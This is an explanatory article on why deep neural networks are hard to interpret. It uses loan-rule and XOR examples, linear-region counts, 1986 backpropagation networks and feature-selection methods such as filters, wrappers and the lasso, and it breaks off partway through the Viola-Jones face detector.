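# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain: learned features, non-linear layers and the black-box problem

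## What features, feature selection and explanation mean

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. To automate loan decisions, for instance, a programmer collects past applications and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers fit those outcomes. A model here is any mathematical construct that takes in data and returns an output. A deep neural network is a model with several layers of simple arithmetic units between its input and its output. These networks recognise images, translate text and sort brain scans into healthy and diseased, often very accurately, but the people who build them usually cannot say why a network gave one answer and not another. This problem was less common with older kinds of model. Researchers commonly give two reasons for the difference, and explaining them requires some vocabulary.

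### Features and pipelines

A feature is a property of the data that a model uses. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* limits the word to a model's input variables, such as the temperature, humidity and air pressure in a model that predicts students' test scores from the weather. Researchers who study neural networks also use it for properties that a network learns to compute during training, such as the presence of a patch of fur in a photograph, which is not itself an input variable.

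In older systems, people made most of the features. For example, a bank's records hold income as an amount, but an analyst may prefer the yes-or-no feature "income is high", which requires picking a cut-off. This loses some information because the model treats all incomes on the same side of the cut-off alike, so an applicant one euro above it counts the same as a millionaire.

A pipeline computes features, selects among them, and fits a model to the ones that remain, each in a separate stage. The selection stage uses a statistical method to produce a list of the features the model may use. It might keep three of the forty columns in a bank's files. Even a reader who doesn't know how the model uses those three then knows that the other thirty-seven played no direct part.

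### One loan rule, as a tree and as a score

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debt or a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not). These three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of applicant, and the rule approves three of them.

Written as a decision tree, the rule is a short series of tests:

- Is income high? If not, refuse.
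- If it is, does the applicant have debt? If not, approve.
- If there is debt, is there a guarantor? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

Anyone can trace an applicant through this in three steps or fewer. A reader can also check claims about all applicants at once, for instance that nobody with a low income gets the loan, because that branch ends at the first test. Every refusal also has a stated reason, either low income or debt without a guarantor. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that this last advantage also holds for larger models. A lender could have hundreds of grounds for refusing credit, each a small set of conditions, and would still need to show a refused customer only one set that applied.

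A linear model can express the same rule. It multiplies each feature's value by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If high income counts for 2 points, no debt for 1 and a guarantor for 1, and the model approves applicants with 3 or more, all eight decisions are the same as before. A reader can see immediately that each feature counts in the applicant's favour and that income counts most. Seeing that income is indispensable takes a small sum, because no debt and a guarantor together make 2, which is not enough.

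"Income counts double" is a weaker finding than it looks, though. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 with approval at 5 give exactly the same eight decisions, but income then counts only 1.5 times as much as each of the others. The sign of each weight reflects the rule, while the ratio between them depends partly on which of several equivalent sets of weights was chosen.

### The same rule in a network

Each unit of a neural network, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, usually with a fixed number called the bias. It then passes the sum through a non-linear function. In Google's worked example, the inputs are 2, −1 and 3 and the weights are −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the products are −2.6, −0.6 and 1.2, and their sum is −2.0. The neuron then applies the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and outputs about 0.12. With ReLU, a common alternative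 that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, it would output 0.

Neurons that work side by side form a layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them is deep. One hidden layer with two ReLU neurons is already enough to see the difficulty. Write each loan feature as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let

- neuron A = ReLU(3 × high income − 1 × no debt + 2 × guarantor + 1)
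- neuron B = ReLU(1 × high income − 2 × no debt + 1 × guarantor + 2)

The network approves when A minus B is 2 or more.

| High income | No debt | Guarantor | Score | A | B | A − B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | refuse |
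| no | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | refuse |

The network makes every decision correctly, but neither neuron represents any part of the rule. Both give "no debt" a negative weight, as if it counted against the applicant. Neuron A outputs 3 for someone who gets the loan and also for someone who does not. The rule exists only in the difference between the two neurons' outputs. In this small case, a reader can recover the score by subtracting one neuron's formula from the other's, but only because neither sum ever falls below zero. When ReLU sets some applicants' sums to zero and leaves others unchanged, the subtraction no longer gives a single formula.

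The weights of a real network are learned in training rather than set by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the training error. This error measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones on the examples it trains on. The test error is the same measure on examples that the programmer held back. A model with low training error and high test error has overfitted, meaning it matches its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Both errors depend only on the model's answers, not on whether its weights are arranged to follow the rule, and the network in the table would score zero on both.

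Some of the mismatch between the weights and the rule is trivial. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explains that for every network, others compute exactly the same function. Multiplying neuron A's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes no applicant's result. Neither does swapping A and B along with their connections. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds that reordering preserves the results whatever non-linear function the neurons use, while rescaling preserves them for ReLU but not for the sigmoid. So the size of a single weight in a ReLU network means little by itself.

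A more serious ambiguity remains even with all the weights fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network got every answer right and was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found many portions of the network that compute XOR on their own. For any one portion, they found several ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps, all consistent with the neurons' values. They also tested candidate algorithms by changing one of an algorithm's intermediate values, making the matching change inside the network and comparing the outputs. They tried only two algorithms this way, and both matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

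The same doubt applies to the loan rule. "High income, and either no debt or a guarantor" gives the same decisions as "high income and no debt, or high income and a guarantor", but the intermediate steps differ, and we cannot tell from a network's answers which steps it takes. A network with six hidden neurons is much smaller than a working system, and larger networks on more complex tasks may allow fewer competing explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues applied the same criteria that researchers use on larger networks. They also question whether a single correct explanation is necessary, since one that predicts the network's behaviour, or lets someone change it, may be good enough.

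### Four meanings of "explain"

Whether the two-neuron network is explainable depends on what "explainable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying in what sense, and he separated several senses that they had treated as one. Three of them concern transparency, or how the model works.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole model, from input to output, in a reasonable time. This is easy for the loan tree, the loan score and the two-neuron network, which has eleven numbers and requires only school arithmetic. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton concludes that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network.

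*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has a meaning of its own. The tree is decomposable because every test in it is a plain sentence, but the network is not, because nobody can say what neuron A represents. Linear models are usually considered decomposable, though Lipton is wary of assuming this too readily. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a weight's meaning depends on which other features were selected. Heavily processed features cause another problem, since a weight on a quantity that nobody understands explains nothing. Lipton notes that linear models often need such features to compete with deep networks, which can start from raw data.

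*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantee, and that people did not understand why its training methods worked well. A bank could have this kind of transparency and still be unable to tell a customer why it refused a loan.

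The fourth sense is the *post hoc explanation*, computed from a model after training. It might be a picture that marks the influential parts of an image, a list of similar past cases, or a sentence in ordinary language. It need not describe how the model works. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions in this way, since the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that explains it. Post hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost, but the explanation can sound plausible and still be false.

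Rudin gives an example of how that happens, using "post hoc explanation" more narrowly to mean a second model built to imitate the first. In the example, the first model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record and never uses race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. Its explanation would then be that the first model predicts a person's re-arrest because they are black, which would be wrong even though the imitation was accurate. Rudin would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

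### What "black box" means

A neural network is a black box in the sense that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read off its reasons, even when every weight is public. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call the term "not quite right". It suggests a sealed container, but researchers understand the mathematical operations, and anyone who has the model can look at its weights. People lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to concepts they care about, such as why a model took a cat for a dog.

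Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from models that a company keeps secret, and some models are both. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-offending, is secret but on Rudin's evidence probably not complicated, so publishing it would explain much of how it works. Publishing a deep network explains much less. It reveals which inputs the network receives and what form the model has, which Rudin grants is a start. But *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* reports that it is often possible to recover a network's weights from its behaviour, up to the order and scale of the neurons, and anyone who did so would have the same unexplained numbers as the owner.

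The same distinction has come up in European law on credit. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan rule, that would mean telling an applicant with a high income and some debt that a guarantor would have been enough.

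### Two proposed causes

Researchers usually give two reasons why deep neural networks are hard to explain. Both appear in *Deep Learning in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2019 review of 16 studies that used brain scans to detect the disease or predict its onset, 12 of them with deep learning alone. The first is that the network extracts and selects features from the images itself, whereas traditional methods may need experts to do this beforehand. Without a special design, it is very difficult to show which features the network extracted. The second is that the network has many hidden, non-linear layers, which make it hard to determine how those features led to the conclusion or how much each one mattered. *Explainability and importance estimate of time series classifier via embedded neural network*, from October 2025, gives the same two reasons, saying that the network selects its features internally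 and that what happens between its connections is "obscured by non-linearity".

The lack of a selection stage and the use of non-linear layers make a network hard to explain in different ways. Without a selection stage, there is no list of the features the model used. Even with such a list, non-linear layers would prevent a reader from following how the model combined them. Deep networks have both properties, so their opacity alone cannot show how much each contributes. Cases with only one of the properties are more informative. The two-neuron loan network has three named inputs, but none of its neurons matches a part of the rule. If a linear score were computed from features that a network had learned, the sum would be easy to follow, but nobody could say what those features represented.

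## From 1969: what non-linear neurons add and what they hide

The two-neuron loan network was effectively a linear model, because ReLU never changed either neuron's sum. Any stack of layers with no non-linear function between them is also a linear model.

In matrix notation, the first layer multiplies the inputs x by a table of weights W1, and the second multiplies the result by another table, W2. Since W2(W1x) = (W2W1)x, a single table can replace both. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show that the biases merge in the same way and that the argument extends to any number of layers. A hundred linear layers with one output therefore reduce to one weight per input, which a reader can interpret in the same way as the loan score. But they can compute only what a single linear layer can, so network designers put non-linear functions between the layers.

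### What a single layer cannot compute

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) made the limits of a single layer famous. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs it can compute AND and OR, but not XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Suppose a perceptron has weights w1 and w2 and bias b. Its sums for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are b and w1 + w2 + b, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b. Its sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total. To compute XOR, the first two sums would have to be zero or less and the other two above zero. The two totals could not then be equal, so no choice of weights and bias lets the perceptron compute XOR.

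The book mentions that larger networks can compute any logical function, though popular accounts sometimes present it as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Its theorem about networks with a hidden layer concerns parity, which extends XOR to any number of inputs and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Such a network can compute parity only if at least one hidden neuron is connected to every input. Networks in which each hidden neuron connects to only a small patch of the input, which were cheaper to build, therefore cannot compute parity.

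Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution from an earlier textbook:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neurons here do have meanings. The first counts the ones, and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is the count, minus 2 if both inputs are 1. The hidden layer also discards information, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same values of h1 and h2 and the output neuron can't distinguish them. This merging makes the last step possible, because a single linear formula can now separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

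The effect of x1 depends on the value of x2, which is called an interaction. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x2 is 1. The average effect of x1 is therefore zero, even though changing it always changes the output. A linear summary misses this interaction. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a set of programming exercises, fits the best linear model to the four cases and gets weights of zero for both inputs and an output of 0.5 everywhere. Those weights wrongly suggest that neither input matters, and methods that assign each input a share of the output have a version of the same problem.

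### One linear formula for each pattern

A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is above zero. Once we know which neurons are active for some input, we can delete the others and multiply out the remaining layers as if they were linear. The XOR network has three such cases if its inputs may be any numbers:

| Active neurons | Where this happens | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 + x2 is 0 or less | y = 0 |
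| h1 only | x1 + x2 is above 0 and at most 1 | y = x1 + x2 |
| both | x1 + x2 is above 1 | y = 2 − x1 − x2 |

A fourth pattern, with h2 active and h1 not, never occurs, because a sum above 1 is also above 0. Each formula is exact and easy to read. Both inputs have a weight of +1 in the second formula and −1 in the third, and the interaction between the inputs comes from the switch between these two formulas.

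*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact in a method called OpenBox. The method runs an example through a trained network, records which neurons are active and multiplies out the weights to get that example's linear formula. The conditions that keep each neuron on or off define the region of inputs where the formula holds. All examples in a region share one formula, and the formulas together reproduce the network's predictions exactly.

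Chu and colleagues tried OpenBox on networks with ten hidden neurons, each trained on 8,000 small pictures of clothing. Ten neurons allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. OpenBox found 78 in a network that told ankle boots from bags, and 23 in one that told coats from pullovers. Each formula has 784 weights for each class, one per pixel, so they displayed the weights as pictures. For boots and bags, the pictures highlighted sensible places such as the heel and ankle, about as clearly as those of an ordinary linear model. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, the network got 86.8% of new pictures right and the linear model 83.9%, but Chu and colleagues say the network's weights formed "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand".

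The cluttered weights were exactly the ones the network used, not an approximation. To get clearer pictures, Chu and colleagues had to train a different network, with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and pushed many of them to zero. Pictures of its weights showed collars and shoulders, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 86.7%. More than 98% of the training pictures fell into a single region, so this network was one linear model for nearly all of them, while a few difficult pictures had their own formulas.

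A complete explanation in this style must give both the formula and the reason the example falls in that region and not the next one. For XOR, the reason is simply that x1 + x2 is above 1. For the clothing networks, each boundary of a region is defined by another weighted sum of 784 pixels.

A weaker form of the approach also works on much bigger systems. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, whose non-linear parts are more complicated than ReLU. Holding those parts fixed at the values they took for one text left a linear map that reproduced the model's output vector with an error of roughly one part in a million. So for one input, even a large language model is almost exactly linear. But a different text needs a different map, so the number of formulas matters.

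### How many formulas there can be, and how many there are

Each hidden neuron is either on or off, so a network with N of them has at most 2^N on-off patterns. The real maximum depends on how the neurons are arranged. With two inputs, each neuron in a single layer splits the plane along a straight line, active on one side and inactive on the other, and eight lines can cut a plane into at most 37 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proved a lower bound on the maximum for deeper networks. By that bound, the same eight neurons in two layers of four can produce at least 44 regions, a figure that also appears in the earlier *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013).

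The gain looks small but grows very quickly as layers are added. Montúfar and colleagues compare the mechanism to folding. In the XOR network, as x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2, the output rises to 1 and then falls back to 0, as if someone had folded the line in the middle and laid 2 on top of 0. If we double the output and feed it into a second copy of the same two neurons, that copy treats both halves of the folded line the same way, so the final output rises and falls twice, in four straight pieces. A third copy makes eight pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, while 20 neurons in one layer can divide a line into no more than 21.

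In general, for a network with n0 inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is at least n0, the number of regions can grow at least as fast as (n/n0)^((L−1)n0) × n^n0. Because L is in the exponent, the possible number of regions rises exponentially with depth, but it rises only polynomially with width.

This result shows what some choice of weights can do. For several years, people often cited such bounds as a measure of how complicated deep networks are, but folding ten times in a row requires each layer's weights to fit the previous layer's folds very precisely. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions networks usually have. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, networks with random weights have on average at most about (number of neurons)^(number of inputs) regions, divided by the factorial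 of the number of inputs, a formula that does not include depth.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow along a single line through the space of inputs. A new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. For one neuron to create many regions, its sum must cross zero many times as the input moves along the line. That takes either very steep changes or careful coordination among the earlier neurons, and random weights are unlikely to produce either. The companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proved that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser reached a similar conclusion for a wider class of non-linear functions in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022).

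The gap is large for one of Hanin and Rolnick's test networks, which had two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. Montúfar and colleagues' bound implies that some choice of weights would give it at least 34 million regions. Hanin and Rolnick's formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608, and networks of this size did start with about that many. To see whether training would raise the number, they had the networks memorise random labels for random points, a task that should favour extra regions, but the number rose only by a small factor.

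Later work supports this. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), recent experiments found that the number of regions near the training examples drops sharply late in training. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes evidence that many neighbouring regions in trained networks have similar formulas, so some of the remaining regions are near-duplicates. Exact counts depend on how a region is defined, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use several definitions that do not agree. Hanin and Rolnick count patterns of active neurons, and two patterns can occasionally share a formula.

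People could not simply read through the regions of a working network, because the number of inputs is the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula, and working networks usually have far more than two inputs. For 784 pixels and 10,000 neurons, the formula gives a number with more than 1,200 digits. In practice, only the regions that contain actual examples matter, but in the worst case every example has its own region, and there are as many formulas as examples. The 2019 result does rule out one popular explanation of the difficulty, which is that typical deep networks owe their complexity to an exponential number of folds. Measured by their number of regions, they are about as complicated as shallow networks with the same number of neurons.

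### Non-linear models that people can read

Non-linearity alone does not make a model unreadable. Decision trees are readable even though they are very non-linear, with output that stays constant and then jumps. They can also handle interactions. A tree for XOR tests whether x1 is 1 and then, on either branch, whether x2 is 1, and the two results explain the output at each of its four leaves. Trees and ReLU networks both cut the input space into regions, but each cut in an ordinary tree tests a single named feature, while a neuron's cut depends on a weighted sum that may involve every input.

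Additive models are another counterexample. They give each input its own curve and add up the results, so a bank's model might have one curve for age and another for income. The curves can bend as much as needed to fit the data, and a reader can still look at them one at a time, because the effect of age does not depend on income. For the same reason, an additive model cannot compute XOR. The proof about the perceptron's sums works unchanged if curves replace the weights.

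So bending the response to a single input makes a network only slightly harder to explain. Explanation gets much harder when a neuron adds several inputs together and then bends the sum, because the effect of each input then depends on the others. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) shows formally that these interactions between inputs arise at the hidden neurons. It also gives a way to find them, which ranks groups of inputs by the strength of their weights into each first-layer neuron and by that neuron's estimated influence on the output. This ranking is a shortcut, needed because thirty inputs have more than a billion possible groups of two or more, too many to test one by one. A single neuron may also contribute to many interactions, and one interaction may be spread over many neurons.

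People are also bad at reading interactions, even on paper. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, a psychology study, gave students graphs about buying cakes in which up to four variables interacted. The study used interactions as a demanding task because interpreting one correctly requires keeping all its variables in mind at once.

Decision trees have the same problem. A tree that computes parity for 20 inputs has to check all 20 on every path, so it ends in 1,048,576 branches. A person can read any single branch but can't make sense of the whole tree. Yet one sentence describes the function: "count the ones and see whether the number is odd". This complicates the case against interactions, because a function in which every input interacts with every other can still be simple for a reader who recognises the rule. The same was true of one of the first networks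 that learned its own hidden features.

### 1986: features that nobody specified

The perceptrons of the 1960s had intermediate, or hidden, neurons, but people set the connections into them by hand, and training adjusted only the last layer. Training a hidden neuron is harder because the examples give the correct final answer but not what the neuron should have output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a solution, backpropagation, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Others had found it independently, and it is still the basis of neural network training.

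The procedure first runs an example forward through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. For a hidden neuron, it adds up the neuron's effects on the error through all its outgoing connections. Finally, it shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

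Suppose the XOR network began with a weight of −1 on h2 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), it would output 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The outgoing weight is positive for h1 and negative for h2, so raising h1 would increase the error and raising h2 would reduce it. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation therefore lowers the weights into h1 from 1 to 0.9 and raises those into h2 from 1 to 1.1. It also changes the biases from 0 and −1 to −0.1 and −0.9, and the outgoing weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1. The output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to −0.07, but the output for (0, 1) also falls, from a correct 1 to 0.42. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the adjustments over all the examples before changing any weight, so each change took account of every example.

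A person can afterwards describe what a neuron means, with phrases such as "counts the ones" or "both are present", but this calculation doesn't use those descriptions.

One of the 1986 networks learned to detect symmetry. It had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to decide whether the second half of the row mirrored the first. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so a model that adds up the inputs separately must fail, as it does for XOR. The network had two hidden neurons. It started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3, and after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the weights into the hidden neurons were:

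| Position in the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Second neuron | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row of the table, mirrored positions have equal weights with opposite signs, so a symmetrical input sums to zero. For 1 0 1 1 0 1, the first neuron's sum is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. Both hidden neurons have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output neuron, which has a positive bias of 6.4, switches on. If the last 1 becomes 0, the first neuron's sum rises to 14.2. It then switches on and, through a weight of −8.8, turns the output off. The second neuron's weights have the opposite signs, so it switches on for imbalances in the other direction.

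During training, the network also learned weights whose sizes are in a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 4, which no one had specified. Each of the eight possible patterns in one half of the row therefore produces a different sum, and only its mirror image in the other half can cancel it. If the three weights were equal, the network could not distinguish patterns with the same number of ones.

Rumelhart and colleagues could explain this network completely, even though it has all the properties that were supposed to make that difficult. It is non-linear, its six inputs interact, and all of them pass through the same two neurons. The twelve weights on those inputs fit in a small table and follow a regular pattern that a reader can check against all 64 possible inputs. It also helped that everyone knew the rule beforehand and could look for it in the weights. Even so, no weight can be interpreted alone.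 The 3.6 makes sense only alongside its mirror-image weight and the other two pairs, and the network would work just as well if a different pair had the largest weights.

In the paper's other, less tidy example, Rumelhart and colleagues drew two family trees with the same structure, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italian people, and turned them into 104 facts such as "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". A network with three hidden layers learned to name the second person in a fact, given the first person and the relationship. It trained on 100 of the facts and got the other four right.

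Each person had a separate input, and the data included no labels for nationality or age. The names passed first through a group of six neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights and found that one neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so the network treated each English person much like their Italian counterpart. This helps to explain how it could answer questions that were not in its training data.

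These are learned features, useful properties that nobody had put into the data. To make them easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change during training, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. They also had the two family trees, so they could compare each neuron's 24 weights with each person's place in the drawing. Even then, they gave meanings to only three of the six neurons, and to none in the two hidden layers above.

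## The 1990s to 2011: pipelines that select their features openly

After training their family-tree network, Rumelhart and colleagues had to work out what its neurons meant. A pipeline makes this step unnecessary because people define the candidate features and the selection stage lists the ones it keeps.

In 1997, few fields worked with more than 40 features, according to Guyon and Elisseeff's *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (2003). Six years later, most papers in the journal issue it introduced used hundreds to tens of thousands. A typical gene study measured the activity of 6,000 to 60,000 genes in fewer than 100 patients. With so many genes and so few patients, some genes will separate the sick from the healthy by chance, and a model that uses them will overfit. Researchers therefore selected features mainly to make prediction more accurate and efficient. They also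 wanted to understand the data, and some methods helped with this more than others.

### Filters: score each feature alone

A filter gives every feature a score before any model exists, ranks the features and keeps the top of the ranking. A common score is the correlation between the feature x and the outcome y:

R = cov(x, y) / √(var(x) × var(y))

The variance (var) measures how much a quantity varies, and the covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities vary together. R runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation. For the eight loan applicants, the correlation with approval is 0.77 for high income and 0.26 each for having no debt and having a guarantor. A filter limited to one column would keep income, and a model that approved everyone with a high income would get seven of the eight applicants right.

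Filters need only one calculation per column, and their simplicity protects them from overfitting when examples are scarce. But the ranking does not show how many features to keep. Guyon and Elisseeff describe one way to decide, which is to add a few columns of random numbers and discard any real feature that scores no better than the random columns.

Scoring features one at a time misses interactions between them. In XOR, each input has zero correlation with the output, so a filter would discard both, and no later stage could recover them. Guyon and Elisseeff use a version of XOR to make this point. They also warn against dropping every feature that looks redundant, because averaging two independent noisy measurements of the same thing reduces the noise by a factor of √2.

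Some filters do evaluate features in combination, but this creates other problems. One called FOCUS searches for the smallest set of features that determines the right answer for every training example. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, imagine running it on medical records that include each patient's social security number. FOCUS would select only that number, because it identifies every patient and so determines every diagnosis in the records. This one-item list would be easy to read, but a model built on it would be useless for new patients.

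### Wrappers: retrain the model on different subsets

Kohavi and John criticize filters for ignoring the model that will use the features. A wrapper instead tests sets of features by training that model on them. It splits the training data in two, trains the model on one part using only some of the features, and measures its accuracy on the other part. It repeats this for many subsets and picks the one with the highest accuracy. The programmer then trains a final model on the chosen features and tests it on examples not used in the search.

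Trying every subset is rarely possible, because 40 features have more than a trillion subsets. A common shortcut, *forward selection*, trains one model per feature, keeps the best feature, then tries adding each of the others to it, and so on. For 40 features that takes at most 820 training runs. *Backward elimination* starts with all the features and removes the least useful one at each step. The two methods can give different answers. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case with three features in which the best single feature isn't part of the best pair. Forward selection picks that feature first and can't remove it, so it misses the best pair. Backward elimination drops that feature first and finds the best pair, but it then can't choose the best single feature if only one is allowed.

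Removing irrelevant features can make a model both more accurate and easier to read. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on an artificial problem with three relevant features and three irrelevant ones. With all six, it built a tree of 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant features, and got 24.3% of cases wrong. With only the three relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

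However, a wrapper's list is easy to misread, because it shows the features the model uses, which may differ from those that matter in the world. Suppose the true rule is "(A and B) or C", and the model can only express a chain of conditions joined by "and". Its best option is C alone, which is right in seven of the eight possible cases. A and B affect the outcome, but they don't appear on the list because this kind of model can't make good use of them.

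Wrappers also treat the model as a black box, using only its accuracy. They therefore work with many kinds of model, and a programmer can put one around a neural network as easily as around a decision tree.

### The lasso: select during training

Embedded methods select features during training. Decision trees do this automatically, since a feature that no test uses has no effect on the prediction. For linear models, the best-known embedded method is the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996).

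Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. With many features, it usually gives each one a nonzero weight, however small. The lasso minimises the same sum but limits the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. This limit shrinks the weights and makes some of them exactly zero.

If the features are uncorrelated and standardised (rescaled to the same average and spread), the lasso moves each ordinary weight towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold. Any weight that would cross zero is set to zero. The table below applies a threshold of 0.5 to three weights and compares the result with two older methods.

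| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best subset of two | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, all weights divided by 1.25 | 2.4 | 0.64 | −0.24 |

The lasso produces zeros because its penalty falls at a constant rate as a weight shrinks. In this uncorrelated case, it minimises ½(w − b)² + 0.5|w| for each feature separately, where b is the ordinary weight and w is the new one. As w moves from b towards zero, the error term grows at a rate equal to the distance already moved, while the penalty falls by 0.5 per unit. The weight of 0.8 therefore moves by 0.5 and stops at 0.3, where the two rates are equal. The weight of −0.3 reaches zero when the error term is growing at a rate of only 0.3, and it stays there because moving in either direction would increase the total. Ridge regression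 penalises the squares of the weights instead. Its penalty falls more slowly as a weight approaches zero, so it makes weights small without making them zero, and no feature drops out.

The remaining weights need careful interpretation because the penalty changes them too. Without it, feature 1 would have a weight of 3.0 instead of 2.5. Tibshirani also tried the lasso on medical data, using eight clinical measures to predict the level of a protein linked to prostate cancer. The lasso kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. The best-subset method chose the same three. Tibshirani then refitted the lasso to 200 randomly altered versions of the data to see how much the weights would vary. Only cancer volume and invasion had ranges that clearly excluded zero, so the selection of prostate weight was less certain.

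### A complete pipeline: finding faces in 2001

Selection also worked on images, if people first turned the pixels into useful candidate features. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), Viola and Jones built a face detector that moved a window of 24 by 24 pixels across the image and enlarged it step by step. Each candidate feature was a pattern of two, three or four neighbouring rectangles within the window, and its value was the total brightness of some of the rectangles minus that of the others. Counting every position, size and shape gave more than 180,000 candidates for a window of 576 pixels. The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), gives the number as 160,000.

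Viola and Jones used a method called AdaBoost to choose among them. At the start, the training images of faces carry equal weight, and so do the images without faces. Each round then has four steps:

1. For every candidate feature, find the cut-off that best separates faces from non-faces.
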